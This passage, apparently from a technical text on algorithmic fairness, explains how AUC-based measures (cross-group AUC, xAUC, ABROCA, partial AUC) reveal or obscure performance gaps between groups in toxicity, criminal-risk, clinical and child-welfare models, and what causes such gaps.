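A model can also improve on one cross-group measure while getting worse on the other. In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) trained one language model on a mixture of comments and another on the same number of comments that mentioned no identity. Leaving out comments that mentioned identities raised the BPSN AUC for comments about gay people from 0.87 to 0.94, but lowered the BNSP AUC from 0.97 to 0.93 and the subgroup AUC from 0.86 to 0.82. The second model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments partly because it was more likely to classify any comment about an identity as harmless, including abusive ones. Its overall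 AUC was 0.973, about the same as the first model's 0.970.

Even the cross-group measures miss a shift in scores that is too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues add two "average equality gaps" to detect such shifts. One compares a group's harmless comments with harmless background comments, and the other compares its toxic comments with toxic background comments. In Perspective's first version, sentences with the word "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99, but harmless sentences with the word scored higher than harmless sentences without it about 76% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This shift may do no harm, because a single well-chosen threshold could still separate toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly, but it could matter to a site that sets a very low threshold.

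### Why Jigsaw dropped its earlier measure

Jigsaw designed its earlier measure, pinned AUC, to capture all these errors in one number. An auditor mixed a group's comments with an equal number drawn at random from the whole data set and calculated the AUC of the mixture. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains why Jigsaw gave it up. Like any AUC for a mixed population, pinned AUC is a weighted average of two within-group and two cross-group values, and the weights depend on how many toxic and harmless comments each part of the mixture contains. The same model can therefore get different results on two data sets with different proportions of toxic comments.

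They demonstrated this by deleting half of the harmless sentences that contained the word "gay". The model did not change, but its pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The model tended to score these sentences too high, so removing half of them gave the worst-ranked pairs less weight. BPSN AUC would stay the same apart from sampling error, because it averages over only one type of pair and doesn't depend on how many there are.

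This matters because the proportions differ widely in real data. Of the 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw collected from online forums, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay people.

### Base rates and the case against equal xAUC

A gap in xAUC can arise even when a score is as accurate as the data allow. The scores for groups A and B are calibrated, yet the gap is 0.22. Positives in group A rank higher because more of them were at high risk to begin with. When a score is calibrated, an auditor can calculate both xAUCs from the distributions of predicted risk in the two groups, without outcome data. The infra-marginality objection to comparing error rates therefore also applies to xAUC gaps, which do not on their own show that anyone faced a different standard.

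Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when groups reoffend at different rates, calling the gap unfair assumes that random non-reoffenders from each group should still face similar risks of misranking. Their own COMPAS model was well calibrated for both races, so differences in recorded risk could account for much of its gap. The gap can still do harm, because a Black defendant who would not have reoffended is ranked as riskier than many white defendants who did. And if biased policing inflated the records of Black defendants, calibration to those records doesn't show that the scores are fair.

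The toxicity results are harder to excuse. Half of the artificial sentences were toxic for every identity, so the groups had equal base rates in the test. A human reader could immediately recognize the harmless sentences from the text, but the first model gave too much weight to a single word. In a case like this, an xAUC gap is good evidence of a fault in the model. It is weaker evidence when the groups' outcomes differ and nothing in the data could have separated the misranked people.

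In medicine, Matos and colleagues advise against xAUC and pairwise ranking fairness, partly because they find the motivation for these measures unclear. Wang and colleagues give a reason to use them: clinics usually apply the same treatment threshold to everyone, so a patient's rank in the whole population determines whether they get care. That is a sound reason to compare patients across groups, but it isn't yet evidence that doing so leads to better care. Wang and colleagues' study of PREVENT did not examine whether the gaps affected anyone's treatment.

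Kallus and Zhou claim less for the measure than some of its later users do. They propose it for diagnosing problems in a score that has no fixed threshold, and they doubt that adjusting scores to equalise it is the right response. An auditor who finds a gap can identify the people whose scores account for most of it, such as the 15 white reoffenders with exceptionally high scores, and investigate what the model leaves out.

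### Closing the gap by rescaling one group's scores

Developers who want to close an xAUC gap can do so without retraining the model. A strictly increasing transformation of one group's scores does not affect either within-group AUC, as shown earlier, but it changes how that group's members rank relative to the other group. Adding half a point to every score in group B brings both xAUCs to 0.76.

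The adjustment lowers the overall AUC slightly, from 0.767 to 0.760, because the adjusted scores no longer reflect the difference in base rates. It worsens calibration more. A score of 1 still means a risk of 40% in group A, but now means 29% in group B. Using one threshold for everyone after the adjustment has the same effect as lowering group B's threshold by half a point on the original scores. The adjustment achieves equalised odds at every threshold, but with a different risk cut-off for each group.

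Kallus and Zhou passed one group's scores from their COMPAS model through an S-shaped curve and adjusted its steepness to minimize the xAUC gap. The two xAUCs went from 0.604 and 0.813 to 0.724 and 0.716, and overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. On the Framingham data, overall AUC hardly changed. They present this to illustrate how much distortion equal xAUC would require, rather than to recommend the adjustment.

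*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a more flexible version for users who want to reduce the gap without losing much overall AUC. It adjusts scores in the group whose positives less often outrank the other group's negatives. The method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For risk scores, this means matching ranks, so a person at the 90th percentile of the adjusted group gets the score at the 90th percentile of the other. FairPOT does this only for a chosen share of the group, beginning with its highest scorers, and leaves all other scores unchanged. The user tries shares from 0% to 100% and picks a compromise between overall AUC and the xAUC gap.

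Moving only the top scorers makes sense if they include most of the group's positives, whose ranking the method is meant to improve. Moving everyone can overcorrect. If FairPOT matched all of group B's scores to group A's, positives from B would outscore negatives from A about 78% of the time, while positives from A would outscore negatives from B about 74% of the time. The gap would be much smaller but would now favour group B, because the method matches the groups' overall scores and doesn't account for the difference in base rates. When a group's scores are too high rather than too low, lowering only the top scores can push them below scores that stay put, which changes the order within the group and therefore its AUC.

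Liu, Shen and colleagues compared FairPOT with three earlier methods, including Kallus and Zhou's curve. On artificial data, bank marketing records and COMPAS records split by sex, FairPOT had the highest overall AUC at every xAUC gap. On 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism diagnoses, it did best at most gap sizes, though another method reached a smaller gap with a large drop in AUC.

The researchers also tested a version that considers only the highest scorers, since a clinic may have room to assess only the top 10% of patients. On three of the four data sets, this version improved the ranking and narrowed the gap among top scorers at almost every setting. Some of the improvement came from retraining the model to rank top scorers better, which the researchers did before applying the adjustment. On the autism data, retraining alone raised the AUC among top scorers from 0.63 to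 0.75.

The autism data also show that the size of the gap isn't enough to decide whether to close it. Doctors had diagnosed autism in 3.1% of male patients and 1.0% of female patients, so even a perfectly calibrated score would probably have an xAUC gap. Raising the scores of female patients would send more of them for assessment, ahead of some male patients with a higher recorded risk. That could be a useful correction if doctors have been overlooking autism in girls and women, but the method can't be used to check this because it relies on the same diagnoses.

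## What causes an AUC gap besides a poor model

Even the best possible predictions can produce an AUC gap. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a population in which everyone gets a coin at random and a forecaster predicts whose coin will land heads. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is labeled with its true chance of heads, which the forecaster reports as the person's risk. People then go at random into two rooms of 20.

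To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

| | Reported risk | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, 12 people | 75% | 9 | 3 |
| Room 1, 8 people | 12.5% | 1 | 7 |
| Room 2, 10 people | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Room 2, 10 people | 40% | 4 | 6 |

The positives are the people whose coins land heads. Each room has 10 positives and 10 negatives, so each has a base rate of 50% and 100 positive-negative pairs. The scores are calibrated in both rooms.

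- In Room 1, the positive has the higher risk in 9 × 7 = 63 pairs, and 9 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 34 pairs are tied. The AUC is (63 + 17) / 100 = 0.80.
- In Room 2, the positive has the higher risk in 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, and 6 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 48 pairs are tied. The AUC is (36 + 24) / 100 = 0.60.

The AUC gap is 0.20 because the coins in Room 1 are more predictable. The forecaster reads every coin in the same way, and nobody could predict the tosses better.

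Hedden checks eleven fairness criteria, including equal error rates, equal precision and equal overall accuracy, and the forecaster violates all of them except calibration within groups. The false-negative rate, for example, is 10% in Room 1 and 40% in Room 2. He concludes that none of the criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a prediction to be fair. Violating one of the others can still be some evidence of unfairness, but its strength depends on what else is known about the groups. Hedden doesn't discuss AUC, but the same reasoning applies to equal AUC.

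The coin forecaster has a performance gap but no training data, which is at odds with how many people in medicine think about bias. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) describes two widespread assumptions: that bias is a measurable difference in performance between demographic groups, such as a difference in AUC, and that the usual cause is training data that underrepresent or misrepresent a group.

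### Replies to the coin argument

Hedden admits that his rooms are unlike races or sexes. Nobody has oppressed the people in Room 2, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. He also expects real groups with equal base rates to have at least similar distributions of risk. If he is right, a large AUC gap between two such groups deserves more suspicion than his example suggests.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that a coin's chance of heads belongs to that coin, because someone can toss it a thousand times and count. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so a model estimates the defendant's risk from what happened to similar people. They compare two car insurers, one that sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record and one that also uses the accidents of other people of the same age. In their view, the second insurer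 fails to treat the driver as an individual, which is wrong unless something outweighs it, as when an emergency doctor uses group statistics to save a patient's life. Predictions of this kind might be acceptable only if the harm from mistakes is also proportionate between groups, which a criterion such as equalised odds might ensure.

Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden's example doesn't rule this out. They allow for a requirement of equal AUC but give no reason for one. The wrong they describe also affects everyone a model scores, as much in the group with the higher AUC as in the other.

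In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Lazar and Stone accept that the gap between the rooms is innocent, because it is a statistical artefact with no stakes and no background of injustice. For real models, they propose that a model is just only if its developer can't improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Their judgment depends on whether the worse performance is avoidable and why it arose. They give the example of exam-monitoring software that works less well on darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. By this standard, an auditor can't judge an AUC gap without finding its cause.

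The cause of an AUC gap is hard to find because we don't know each person's true risk. A model may give everyone in a group a risk near the average because their outcomes really are that uncertain, or because it lacks the information to tell them apart. Dorst's *Bayesian Injustice* illustrates the second case with two buckets of coins. Each coin has either a ⅔ or a ⅓ chance of landing heads, and the mix is the same in both buckets, but an observer knows more about the coins in one of them. Suppose the observer has seen one toss of each coin in the first bucket and two of each in the second. Ranking the coins by number of heads then separates those that favour heads from those that favour tails with an AUC of 0.67 in the first bucket and 0.74 in the second.

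Unlike Hedden's gap, this one would close if the observer tossed the coins in the first bucket again. The gap also disadvantages the bucket the observer knows less about. Someone who can bet on only ten coins from two large buckets will almost certainly take them all from the second, where a coin can show two heads in a row. Dorst applies the same reasoning to graduate admissions, where a department may know more about applicants from prestigious universities.

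### How the spread of risk determines the AUC

When a score is calibrated, the distribution of predicted risks in a group determines the AUC in that group. For two members of the group drawn at random, let *H* be the higher predicted risk and *L* the lower.

1. The chance that the higher-risk person is the positive and the other the negative is *H*(1 − *L*). The chance of the reverse is *L*(1 − *H*).
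2. The first chance minus the second is *H* − *L*, the difference between the two risks. Let *D* be the average of this difference over all draws.
3. The two chances together average 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. This is how often a random draw contains one positive and one negative.

The share of such pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly is therefore *D* divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives

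AUC = ½ + ½ × *D* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)].

The quantity 2*p*(1 − *p*) is also the maximum value of *D*, reached when every risk is 0% or 100%. So the AUC depends on how spread out the risks are relative to the maximum possible spread. In Hedden's example, the maximum is 0.5 in both rooms. *D* is 0.3 in Room 1 and 0.1 in Room 2, so the AUCs are again 0.80 and 0.60. In groups A and B, *D* is 0.215 and 0.166, but the maximum differs in the same proportion, so both AUCs are 0.76.

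A small change to group B would create a gap. Suppose its base rate stays at 20%, but the scores of its positives and negatives have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, with averages of 0.125 and −0.125 respectively. Each score still corresponds to the same risk as before (for example, 40% for a score of 1 in both groups), so the model remains calibrated. But the members of group B are now much more alike, which lowers their AUC to 0.64. The resulting AUC gap of 0.12 comes entirely from who is in the group.

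Medical statisticians face this problem when they test a model in a new hospital. A model developed on all adults will often have a lower AUC in a clinic that treats only elderly patients with heart failure, even if its predicted risks are correct for them. Statisticians attribute the drop to case mix and measure its effect with the model-based concordance, which is the AUC the model would have in a given group if all its predicted risks were correct. An auditor can calculate it without outcome data by putting the predicted risks into the formula above.

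For the altered group B, the model-based concordance is 0.64. If the auditor also observes an AUC of 0.64 in that group, case mix accounts for the whole gap with group A. If the observed AUC is 0.60, case mix accounts for 0.12 of the gap, and errors in the model's predictions account for the remaining 0.04.

This method's weakness is that it uses the model's own predictions. If a bank knows only its applicants' postcodes, the model-based concordance will be low, and the AUC gap will look like an effect of case mix even though the bank could have closed it by asking about income.

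### An example from intensive care

The cause of a real gap can be hard to identify. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from a US hospital to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within 30 days, using data from the patient's first six hours in intensive care. The table gives results by age for 9,806 patients whose records were not used in training.

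| Age | Deaths | AUC | Average predicted risk minus death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 5.8% | 0.95 | +0.4 points |
| 50–64 | 8.9% | 0.90 | 0.0 points |
| 65–79 | 11.4% | 0.88 | −0.5 points |
| 80 and over | 17.1% | 0.85 | −0.3 points |

The gap between the youngest and oldest patients is 0.10, and their confidence intervals are far apart. Yet the average predicted risk is almost exactly right at every age. (Even so, the researchers found that the model underestimated deaths by about 3 points among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk.)

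The formula suggests that, if the predictions were fully calibrated, two random patients aged 80 or over would differ in risk by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for patients under 50. The older patients' risks are therefore more spread out in absolute terms, but their average difference is further below its maximum, which is 28 points for the oldest group and 11 points for the youngest.

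These figures could have several causes. Deaths among the oldest patients may depend more on factors missing from the first six hours of records, such as frailty or a later decision to limit treatment. The model may also have learned less about these patients. The AUC also ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across types of intensive care unit, so such differences are not limited to demographic groups.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

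Pfohl and colleagues explain more systematically when to expect unequal performance. They consider the best possible predictor, which outputs the true risk for anyone with a given set of inputs, and distinguish four simple ways two groups can differ.

| | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of inputs is | The risk that goes with given inputs | One group is older, but 70-year-olds have the same risk in both |
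| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with given inputs | How common each set of inputs is | The same blood pressure means a higher risk in one group |
| Label shift | The base rate | The inputs of positives, and those of negatives | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms |
| Presentation shift | The inputs of positives or negatives | The base rate | A disease is equally common but has different symptoms |

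The first two types apply when the inputs help cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer. The other two apply when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Real groups often differ in more than one way. If the score is the only input, groups A and B are a case of covariate shift, because a given score means the same risk in both groups but is more common in one.

The best possible predictions don't guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the four settings. The best predictor outputs true risks, but its performance depends on how those risks are distributed, which usually differs between groups. More data or a more representative sample can't remove the difference.

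In Pfohl and colleagues' simulated example of presentation shift, the average of the single input differs between positives and negatives by 2 standard deviations in one group and by 1 in the other. The best achievable AUCs are therefore 0.92 and 0.76. No model that uses only this input can close the gap without ranking the first group less accurately.

In their example of label shift, the means of the positive and negative cases are 2 standard deviations apart in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 10% in the other. The best achievable AUC is 0.92 in both. A difference in base rates alone can't explain an AUC gap if the labels are correct and the model is good.

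### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues use a weighted comparison to test whether a known difference between groups explains a performance gap. The auditor chooses a variable to control for, such as the inputs, the outcome or the score. The auditor then weights each person in the population by the probability that someone with the same value of that variable belongs to the group, which gives the weighted population the group's mix of values. The auditor subtracts the model's performance in the weighted population from its performance in the group. If the result is zero, the variable explains the gap.

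Suppose a calibrated model gives everyone a risk of either 10% or 40%. One group has 80 people at 10% and 20 at 40%, and the other has 20 at 10% and 80 at 40%. The AUC is 0.68 in the first group, 0.61 in the second and 0.70 in the whole population, so the model appears to perform poorly for the second group. An auditor can control for the score by giving everyone at 10% a weight of 0.2 and everyone at 40% a weight of 0.8, so that the population has the same mix of risks as the second group. The population's AUC then falls to 0.61, so the mix of risks explains the whole difference between the second group and the population.

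Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. The results largely matched their theory. For models that did not use group membership, controlling for the inputs explained the differences only under covariate shift or when people's groups could be determined from the inputs. Controlling for the outcome explained them only under label shift. Adding group membership as an input generally improved predictions except under covariate shift, where it provides no information about the outcome beyond what is in the other inputs.

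They also used census data from California to predict two outcomes across racial and ethnic groups. The first was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding group membership helped only a little. The second was whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Here the inputs generally did not explain the differences, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, so a model without it was missing something about how the inputs relate to the outcome. The same kind of gap can therefore call for different responses.

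Controlling for a variable such as age can't reliably distinguish a poor model from a real difference between groups. Suppose a model predicts badly for people over 80 because its training data included few of them, and one group contains many more people over 80 than the other. Predictions for people over 80 are equally bad in both groups, so controlling for age makes the difference disappear. The auditor might then attribute the gap to the population, even though the developer could have reduced it by collecting more data on older people. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a model that ignores group membership passes this test no matter how bad its predictions are. Controlling for the score has the same weakness as any test of sufficiency, because badly fitted scores can satisfy it.

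### Errors in the outcome labels

The explanations so far assume that the labels are right. To see what happens when they are not, let α be the share of recorded positives who are really negatives, and β the share of recorded negatives who are really positives. Suppose also that, among people with the same true outcome, the errors are unrelated to the score. Each pair of a recorded positive and a recorded negative is then one of three types:

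- Both labels are right, in a share (1 − α)(1 − β) of pairs. The recorded positive scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC.
- Both labels are wrong, in a share αβ of pairs. The probability is 1 minus the true AUC.
- One label is wrong, in all other pairs. The two people have the same true outcome, so the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up gives

observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5).

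If α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as 0.725. If one group has these label errors and the other has accurate labels, the measured gap will be 0.075 even though the model ranks both groups equally well.

Label errors also make the AUC depend on base rates, which it otherwise does not. Suppose that doctors diagnose 90% of the people who have a disease and wrongly diagnose 5% of those who don't, in two groups with base rates of 20% and 5%. Then 18% of the diagnoses are wrong in the first group and 51% in the second, because the second has many more healthy people for every sick one. A model with a true AUC of 0.80 in both groups would have an AUC of 0.74 in the first and 0.64 in the second when measured against these diagnoses.

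Label errors related to the score can instead raise the observed AUC. In the earlier example with six people, three positives had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, three negatives had scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the AUC was 0.72. If nobody tests the positive who scored 0.4, and the hospital records that person as a negative, the AUC rises to 0.88 because the model's worst mistake is no longer recorded as one.

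Many clinical models, including those that predict sepsis, treat untested patients as negatives. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) call it disparate censorship when doctors test two groups at different rates, and undertesting when doctors are less likely to test members of one group than equally at-risk members of another. Equal testing rates do not rule out undertesting, because a group at higher risk may need more tests. Chang and colleagues cite earlier findings of lower colon cancer screening rates among Black patients and bias in cardiac evaluations of women. A model trained on such records may learn that undertested patients are at low risk, which gives doctors another reason not to test them.

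Whether undertesting leads to a gap depends on how the groups differ. If they have the same distribution of inputs and the same risk for given inputs, a model trained on the faulty labels will rank both equally well against the true outcomes, with no gap in AUC or cross-group AUC. An audit using the recorded outcomes could still show a gap, because it counts more of one group's positives as negatives. If the groups differ in their inputs or in their risk for given inputs, some patterns of undertesting can make the model's ranking worse for one group. Chang and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift, there is no gap if doctors undertest only the lower-risk group. They make strong assumptions, including that the inputs perfectly separate positives from negatives.

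### Other measures that rely on the same labels

Every measure that compares predictions with outcomes has this weakness, including cross-group AUC, calibration, precision and both error rates. Only the rate at which each group is flagged can be calculated without outcomes. But the same error in the recorded outcomes can affect these measures very differently. The table shows the effect in the original group B, with a threshold of 0.5, if half of its positives go unrecorded regardless of their scores.

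| | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| False-negative rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 20% |
| Precision | 44% | 22% |
| Observed rate of positives (average prediction: 20%) | 20% | 10% |

If half of the real cases go unrecorded at random, the false-negative rate doesn't change, because the recorded positives are a random sample of the real ones. The AUC falls only slightly. Precision halves, and a perfectly calibrated score appears to overstate risk by a factor of two. The AUC is therefore one of the more reliable measures when cases are missing at random, but it is less reliable if the missing cases are mostly low scorers.

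A label can also be accurate but record the wrong thing. Keeling describes a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that American health systems used to enrol sick patients in a care programme. At the same risk score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify automatically. The model used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need, and less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

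A score that uses cost as a proxy for medical need could predict cost very well in both groups, with no AUC gap and good calibration, and still be unfair. Computing AUC against need instead of cost might not reveal the problem either. If spending on Black patients is lower by the same proportion at every level of need, ranking patients by cost within each group gives the same order as ranking them by need. Both within-group AUCs are then as high as they would be for a score that measured need directly. The bias appears only in comparisons between groups, such as whether Black and white patients with the same score are equally sick.

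### Finding the cause of a gap

An auditor should check the labels first, because every other check relies on them. Reviewing every patient's chart is usually too expensive, but independent reviewers can examine a random sample from each group. The sample has to include untested patients, or it will miss cases that went unrecorded for lack of testing. If the gap shrinks when the auditor recalculates it with the reviewers' labels, label errors caused at least part of it.

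A developer can test whether an AUC gap comes partly from too little training data by adding records from the group with the lower AUC. Keeling gives the example of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar that is more strongly associated with stroke in women over 55 than in younger women. A model trained mostly on younger women may apply the weaker association to everyone. If the older women's AUC keeps rising as the developer adds more of their records, too little data is part of the cause, but if it levels off, more records of the same kind won't help.

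Better inputs may still help at that point. A developer might add a measure of frailty to the intensive care model and see whether the AUC rises among patients over 80. If it does, the model was missing information. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because some other input might still help.

Weighted comparisons and the model-based concordance are most informative after these checks. A gap that disappears when the auditor compares people with similar risks probably reflects the group's case mix, provided that the labels are sound, more data no longer help, and the developer has tried the obvious inputs. Closing such a gap would mean ranking the other group less accurately. A gap that better data or inputs would reduce is avoidable in Lazar and Stone's sense. If it affects a disadvantaged group, the developer has a reason to fix it even when the scores are calibrated.

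## Crossing curves, unused thresholds and small samples

Before looking for the cause of an AUC gap, an auditor should check that the gap describes the two ROC curves well and is unlikely to be due to chance. Very different curves can have the same AUC. Suppose the ROC curves of groups E and F each consist of two straight lines that meet at a corner.

| | False-positive rate at the corner | True-positive rate at the corner | AUC |
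|---|---|---|---|
| Group E | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Group F | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

The curves cross at a false-positive rate of 33%. If a college accepts false alarms for 20% of the students who would stay, it finds 60% of the future dropouts in group E and 40% in group F. If it accepts false alarms for 40%, it finds 70% in E and 80% in F. The AUC gap is zero because E's advantage below 33% cancels F's advantage above it.

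The group with the higher AUC can have more errors. In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) give an example of two models that each rank ten people, five of them positives. The models have AUCs of 0.84 and 0.64, but when the user flags the top five people in each ranking, the first model makes four errors and the second makes two. If the rankings came from two groups instead, the group whose AUC was 0.20 higher would have twice as many errors.

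### ABROCA, the area between two curves

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed a measure that doesn't let such differences cancel. The Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA, is

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC₁(*x*) − ROC₂(*x*)| d*x*, for *x* from 0 to 1,

where ROC₁(*x*) and ROC₂(*x*) are the two groups' true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of *x*. For groups E and F, the calculation has two parts:

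1. To the left of the crossing, E's curve is higher. The region between the curves is a triangle with a base of 1/3 and a height of 0.2, so its area is 0.033.
2. To the right, F's curve is higher. The triangle has a base of 2/3 and a height of 0.1, so its area is also 0.033.

The difference in AUC is one area minus the other, which is zero, and the ABROCA is their sum, 0.067. ABROCA is never smaller than the absolute difference in AUC, and the two are equal when the curves don't cross.

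The absolute value removes the sign, so an ABROCA of 0.067 doesn't show which group has the better curve, or over what range. Gardner, Brooks and Baker used it so that a model that works better for a minority would also count as unfair. An auditor who needs the direction has to look at the plotted curves.

ABROCA also compares groups at equal false-positive rates, not at equal thresholds, so it is zero for groups A and B even though a shared threshold gives them different error rates.

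Gardner, Brooks and Baker tested five models that predict who will drop out of an online course, using data from 44 courses and more than a million test students. Average ABROCA between men and women ranged from 0.018 to 0.035. (The paper gives ABROCA's practical range as 0.5 to 1, but the area between two curves above the diagonal can't exceed 0.5.) The model with the lowest ABROCA had an average AUC of only 0.558. A model that barely beats chance has both curves close to the diagonal, which leaves little room between them. The most accurate model, a classification tree with an AUC of 0.715, had the second-lowest ABROCA, 0.028.

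### Hand's objection to averaging over thresholds

Even when curves don't cross, the AUC combines performance at many thresholds, and it has to weight them somehow. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that these weights are incoherent. For calibrated scores, the argument goes as follows:

1. The relative harm of the two mistakes determines the best threshold, such as a risk of 20% when a missed positive is four times as bad as a false alarm.
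2. An evaluator who doesn't know the relative harm can average the loss over many possible values, giving each a weight.
3. If the weights follow the distribution of the model's own predicted risks, the average loss is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − AUC), where *p* is the base rate. Choosing the model with the highest AUC therefore amounts to using those weights.

But how bad it is to miss a disease doesn't depend on which model a hospital uses. Hand compares using the AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on how tall each person is.

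Hand was comparing models, but the objection also applies to comparing groups with different score distributions. In group A, 40% of people have a predicted risk below 20%, compared with 61% in group B. The AUC therefore gives 40% of its weight in group A, and 61% in group B, to situations where a missed positive is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses weights chosen in advance. It is the fraction by which a model reduces expected loss compared with one that can't separate positives from negatives at all. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) recommend default weights that peak where the threshold equals the base rate. Because the base rates of A and B differ, applying these defaults to each group separately would again give the groups different weights. To avoid this, an auditor would have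 to choose one set of weights for both.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. If every cost ratio on a scale from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen person, the expected loss also falls linearly as the AUC rises, with costs weighted the same way for every model. This reply is stronger as mathematics than as a description of practice, because real users do miss the best threshold but rarely choose one at random.

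Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?*, show that the problem remains when counting correct decisions instead of costs. They allow an exception for users who select a fixed share of people, such as a clinic that can examine only a limited number of patients. Averaging over possible shares treats every model alike, but the AUC weights all shares from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is seldom realistic. For the exception to cover a comparison of groups, each group would also need its own quota. The clinic in the earlier example had a single waiting list instead, and admitted 42% of group A and 23% of group B.

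Both sides accept the AUC as a measure of how well scores separate positives from negatives, so the objection doesn't undermine using an AUC gap to compare ranking. But it is a good reason not to assume that equal AUCs mean equally good decisions.

### Partial AUC and children at risk of out-of-home placement

If users will only choose thresholds within a certain range, an auditor can leave out the rest of the ROC curve. The partial AUC is the area under the curve between two chosen false-positive rates. For false-positive rates up to 20%, the partial AUC is 0.06 in group E and 0.04 in group F, so the average true-positive rates over that range are 30% and 20%. Unlike ABROCA, the partial AUC shows which group the model works better for in that range.

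Replying to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) recommend partial AUC in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. They argue that it is useful even when only one threshold matters, because a model that works well only at that threshold may fail when the population changes.

Gorham, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, used partial AUC to compare four models that predict which children will enter foster care or another out-of-home placement within a year. The data covered 31,518 children in two Ohio counties with Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, and only 327 of them had a placement. The aim was to offer families support beforehand. Too many false alarms would waste limited support places, so the researchers considered only false-positive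 rates of 10% or less. They standardised the partial AUC so that 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect ranking.

| Model | Black children | White children | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without race | 0.536 | 0.567 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression with race | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.11 |
| Boosted decision trees without race | 0.575 | 0.574 | 0.95 |
| Boosted decision trees with race | 0.580 | 0.583 | 0.81 |

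Reversing the standardisation makes the one significant difference easier to interpret. Averaged over false-positive rates from 0% to 10%, the first model identified about 12% of the Black children and 18% of the white children who later entered a placement. Random selection would have identified 5% of each group.

The evidence of bias in that model is suggestive at best. Only 43 Black children had a placement, and one *p*-value of 0.02 among four tests is not strong evidence. The data also contain about 26 monthly records per child. If the researchers' resampling treated those records as independent, the confidence intervals are too narrow.

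The other three results don't establish equal performance either. The full ROC curves were better for white children in all four models, and the curves for the boosted trees were close only at false-positive rates below about 15%. If the programme flagged more children, its false-positive rate could rise into the range that the partial AUC leaves out. Even within the range that the partial AUC covers, Gorham and colleagues saw a difference in true-positive rates for both logistic regressions at a false-positive rate of 10%. They advise checking the specific threshold before using a model.

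### The standard error of an AUC

Any AUC from a sample is an estimate. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives its approximate standard error:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀).

Here *A* is the AUC, *n*₁ the number of positives and *n*₀ the number of negatives. *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. The formula includes these terms because the pairs overlap, so one positive with an unusually low score affects every pair that includes that person.

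| Positives | Negatives | Standard error of an AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 0.039 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 0.038 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 0.012 |

With 50 positives, extra negatives hardly help. The 95% confidence interval for the smallest sample runs from about 0.72 to 0.88.

Suppose an auditor compares a group of the smaller size with one ten times as large. The standard error of the difference in AUC is √(0.039² + 0.012²), or about 0.04, so the measured AUCs must differ by about 0.08 to be significantly different at the 5% level. A true difference of 0.08 would be detected only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.11 to have an 80% chance of detection.

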